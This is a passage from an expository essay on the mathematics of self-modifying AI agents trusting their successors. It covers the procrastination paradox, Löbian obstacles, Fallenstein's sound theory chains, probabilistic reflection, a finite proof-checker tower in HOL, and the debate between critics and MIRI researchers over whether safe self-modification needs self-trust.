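2. If it does not, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n + 1 will press it.
3. Since Tₙ₊₁ is sound, an agent after n + 1 will press it in that case.
4. Either way, some agent after n presses the button.

Agent n therefore leaves the button alone. So does every other agent, and nobody ever presses it.

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved the general theorem, which Yudkowsky (2013) reports in a workshop note. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. The story about the button can be turned into a proof if a program can list the theories. The diagonal lemma gives a formula D(n) equivalent to "Tₙ does not prove that D(m) holds for some m greater than n". By the four steps above, with D(n) in place of "agent n presses the button", every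 Tₙ proves that D(m) holds for some m greater than n. So D(n) is false for every ordinary number n, and every Tₙ has proved a falsehood about the ordinary numbers.

PA can verify each of these proofs, so Tₙ also refutes D(n + 1), D(n + 2) and so on, one at a time. In any model of Tₙ, the button is pressed only at a time later than every ordinary number. The theories are ω-inconsistent, like the beliefs Christiano's reasoner has about G.

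A finite chain does not have this defect, because its last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button. The weakening that Löb's theorem forces on each generation is therefore useful, since it guarantees that some agent eventually presses the button. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), simple designs for agents that treat their future versions as part of the environment either allow endless procrastination or cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites.

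### A sound chain for some goals

If somebody overwrites the file, a calculation that simulates the world up to that moment can reveal it, provided the world is computable. But no finite calculation will reveal that nobody ever presses the button.

For a goal like the file's safety, an agent needs to know only that its successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the successor's theory extends PA and proves that a certain action keeps the file safe, but the action in fact leads to the file being overwritten. PA could prove by calculation that the file is overwritten, so the successor's theory would also prove that the action doesn't keep the file safe, and would be inconsistent.

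Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses this fact to build an endless chain of true theories. Each Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA cannot prove that no n codes such a proof, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

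To show that T₀ is consistent if ZFC is, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. The condition in Tₙ's axiom is then false, so Tₙ proves no more than PA. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus the consistency of PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that every theory in such a finite sequence is consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is, and the same follows for the rest of the chain.

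Each theory still proves something the next does not. But from some point on, all of them have the same *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a standard measure of a theory's strength, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. The agents can therefore keep building successors of comparable strength, as long as their goal is to prevent something rather than bring something about.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but finds that they have "a nonstandard flavor". It suggests instead letting the successor think but not act. The first agent then only has to approve conclusions one at a time, rather than vouch in advance for everything the successor might decide. In a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of the source code off limits.

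### Procrastination with probabilities

Christiano's probability function is not limited by Löb's theorem, so agents that share it might be able to trust each other without weakening their theories. A 2014 MIRI notice mentions Fallenstein's technical report *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. The procrastination failure is easy to reproduce. Let Sₙ be the sentence "some agent after n presses the button", and let agent n press it if and only if the probability of Sₙ is below 1.

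- If P(Sₙ) is below 1, then by the outer reflection principle P is certain that P('Sₙ') is below 1. P is therefore certain that agent n presses the button, so P(Sₙ₋₁) is 1.
- If P(Sₙ) is 1, then P(Sₙ₋₁) is also 1, because Sₙ implies Sₙ₋₁.

P therefore gives each of these sentences probability 1, and no agent presses the button. If the agents instead press the button whenever the probability is below 0.99, the same argument shows that every Sₙ has a probability of at least 0.99. Again no agent presses the button, so infinitesimal errors are not the cause.

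Taylor's version uses reflective oracles. Let Sₙ now be a program that outputs 1 if some agent after n presses the button. Sₙ cannot check infinitely many agents, so it uses the oracle to produce a random bit with the same probabilities as "agent n + 1 presses the button or Sₙ₊₁ outputs 1". Agent n asks the oracle about Sₙ with threshold p = 1, and presses the button if the answer is 0.

Suppose some Sₙ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then so does Sₙ₊₁, since it is no more likely than Sₙ to output 1. The oracle must answer 0 about Sₙ₊₁, so agent n + 1 is certain to press the button. But then Sₙ is certain to output 1, which contradicts the supposition. Every Sₙ therefore outputs 1 with certainty, and at this probability the oracle may give either answer. If it always answers 1, nobody presses the button, even though every program's output indicates that somebody will. If it always answers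 0, everybody presses it. Procrastination is therefore possible with the oracle, but unavoidable for the agents with Christiano's function.

Some readers doubted that a problem about infinitely many agents mattered. One defence of studying it is that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, so these formalisms have not captured how people reason about such cases. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. If pressing the button n steps from now is worth 0.9ⁿ, pressing it now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so an agent that compares the two presses it immediately. However, the restriction has an odd consequence for some things people care about. It implies that if a flourishing civilisation ended late enough, that would be almost as good as its lasting forever.

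### Drescher's decision problem

An agent also uses its self-knowledge when it predicts what would happen if it took an action. In the discussion of Christiano's theorem, Gary Drescher gave an example where this prediction is wrong. Let G now be equivalent to P('G') < 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true. Action B always yields 5. Since P(G) is 0.1, A seems to have an expected value of 9.

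Suppose the agent uses the probabilities that the symbol P describes to calculate the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking that action. P can be coherent, satisfy the outer reflection principle and still assign probability 1 to the agent choosing B. The table shows probabilities that would lead to this choice, where δ is a positive infinitesimal.

| Action | Probability of the action with G true | Probability of the action with G false | Expected payoff given the action |
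|---|---|---|---|
| A | δ | 0 | 0 |
| B | about 0.1 | about 0.9 | 5 |

Given that the agent chooses A, G is certain and A yields nothing. The agent therefore chooses B, which is consistent with its giving A almost no probability. P(A) and P(A and G) are both exactly 0. The outer principle requires the symbol's values for these sentences to be smaller than every ordinary fraction, but it does not constrain their ratio. Christiano's fixed-point proof still works if we keep only functions that give A probability 0 and are certain of the numbers in the row for A.

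Fallenstein had run into a similar problem and thought the reflection principle was too weak for such decisions. The principle constrains the agent's probabilities, but not its conditional probabilities given an action it is certain not to take. Extending the principle to those conditional probabilities creates another problem. To evaluate an inferior action, the agent would have to imagine a world in which it takes that action. If its beliefs in that world also satisfied the principle, it would see there that the action was inferior and would not take it.

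The chicken step, in which an agent takes any action to which P('…') assigns exactly 0, doesn't help much either. It would give the agent a coherent way to imagine taking A, but the imagined world would assign itself probability 0. Fallenstein proposed exploring a method closer to classical game theory, in which the agent calculates each action's payoff from the problem description without conditioning on its own choice. A is then worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the agent takes it. The later agents with reflective oracles choose this way.

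### A finite tower in a proof checker

A finite tower of theories is enough for a software system that expects only a limited number of updates. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented one in HOL, a form of higher-order logic that has proof-checking software. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) describe how it works. The tower rests on *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. Fallenstein and Kumar's software defines a copy of HOL inside HOL. If a formula can be proved in the copy by assuming that n inaccessible cardinals exist, the software can prove that the formula is true by assuming that n + 1 exist. A system that makes the stronger assumption can therefore approve an update that relies on the weaker one, and a large enough n allows any chosen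 number of updates.

The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported towers of arbitrary depth in a general-purpose logic on a computer, and considered the work an important milestone. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried it on a self-updating program. They also seemed to have no program inside HOL that could check the proofs attached to an update, which a self-updating program would need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with the reviewer and reported that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed further development.

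### Does safe self-modification need self-trust?

Critics of this research have mostly accepted the theorems but questioned whether they would ever obstruct a safe AI. One critic, who had worked on program verification, argued in an online debate that an agent can choose successors that are easy to check. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and verify a simplified model with only those groups, or it could demand a separate safety proof for every change. He saw no need for the agent to prove that all its proofs are sound, and he asked for a concrete case in which the obstacle would arise.

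A MIRI researcher replied that requiring a proof for every change leads to the tiling problem. People who propose this rule think it is safe because they believe that whatever has been proved safe is safe. An agent that follows the rule needs the same belief to approve a successor that will go on approving changes. Neither the designers nor the first agent can examine the millionth version in detail, so they have to reason about the process that produced it. The researcher admitted that the only concrete examples were toy models, since nobody could write down a general AI of any kind.

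Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends largely on what the agent must prove for itself. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, presents a working system in which programs can modify the interpreter that runs them. A *gate* accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result, and a small fixed program checks the proof. For example, the gate accepts a change that makes a number multiply the values it is applied to, so applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Programs can also change a gate's rules, but only through the gate one level up.

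Each proof in Amin's system concerns a single change, and the overall guarantee follows from how the changes combine. The designers can prove that guarantee from outside, so the system never has to prove its own trustworthiness. This supports the critic's view for systems that follow a fixed rule. It does not help an agent that approves a change only after proving that its own goal will be achieved, because achieving the goal depends on all the changes its successors will make. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's later work on tiling, asks whether researchers should settle for the more modest fixed-rule systems. The commenter suggests keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting the AI below it become very powerful.

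Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers objected more broadly, because they expected real AI systems to rely on heuristics and use proof only where it was useful. One thought that a probabilistic reasoner could trust itself based on the kind of evidence people use to judge their own reliability. Another thought that even an AI based on proof could use easier solutions, such as a finite tower or a modular design in which the agent improves some components while preserving a few weak properties.

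Soares conceded much of this, including that probably nobody would be able to prove strong claims about advanced AI systems. He denied that MIRI wanted to build AI out of theorem provers. He argued that a heuristic approximates something, and if the thing it approximates would fail, the heuristic probably will too. He added that MIRI had tried a modular approach, which did not help, and that a finite tower treats a symptom without explaining the underlying problem.

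The button gives Soares some support, since agents that use probabilities, like those that use proofs, don't press it. So does *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), which finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these standard logics. But the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, which appeared in the same month as Soares's reply, confirms the reviewers' hope that probabilistic reasoners can come to trust their later beliefs without proving them sound.

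Other critics asked why anyone should study this model. One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* said that a self-improving AI could equally well be modelled on the Chinese economy or on a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and that with perhaps ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal model is useful because people can see exactly what it cannot do. For example, the paper's method fails for agents that maximise expected utility, because new evidence can overturn a probabilistic conclusion but not a proof. He compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a practical chess program, but someone who cannot give it does not yet understand the problem. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, though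 it does not include an estimate of how likely the later steps are to lead to a real system.

### Trust without proof

Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their design. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on design preservation for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the plan that looks best by its original probabilities and does not reconsider it as evidence comes in.

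They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to taking the best ordinary action available. Suppose that on Monday the agent could install a rule that makes it turn left on Tuesday if it sees a red light. They assume that installing the rule has the same expected value as choosing to turn left in that situation, and that the agent expects its choice on Tuesday to fit in the best possible way with what it does on Monday. The agent therefore expects no gain from installing the rule. These assumptions already include much of the trust that the theorem is about, and the proof also requires the agent to be logically omniscient.

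*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove that last requirement by giving the agent a logical inductor's estimates in place of exact probabilities. If the agent's expectation about its later choice is off by ε, its preference for modifying itself can be at most ε, so the argument does not amplify the error. The paper claims that, under further conditions, such errors average out to 0 over time. One version of the result requires the agent's choices in different situations to be probabilistically independent. Another drops this condition, but then the agent may settle for a plan that is not the best overall unless it keeps exploring its environment. In both versions, the agent can still prefer to modify itself at particular moments, because only the long-run average has to be 0.
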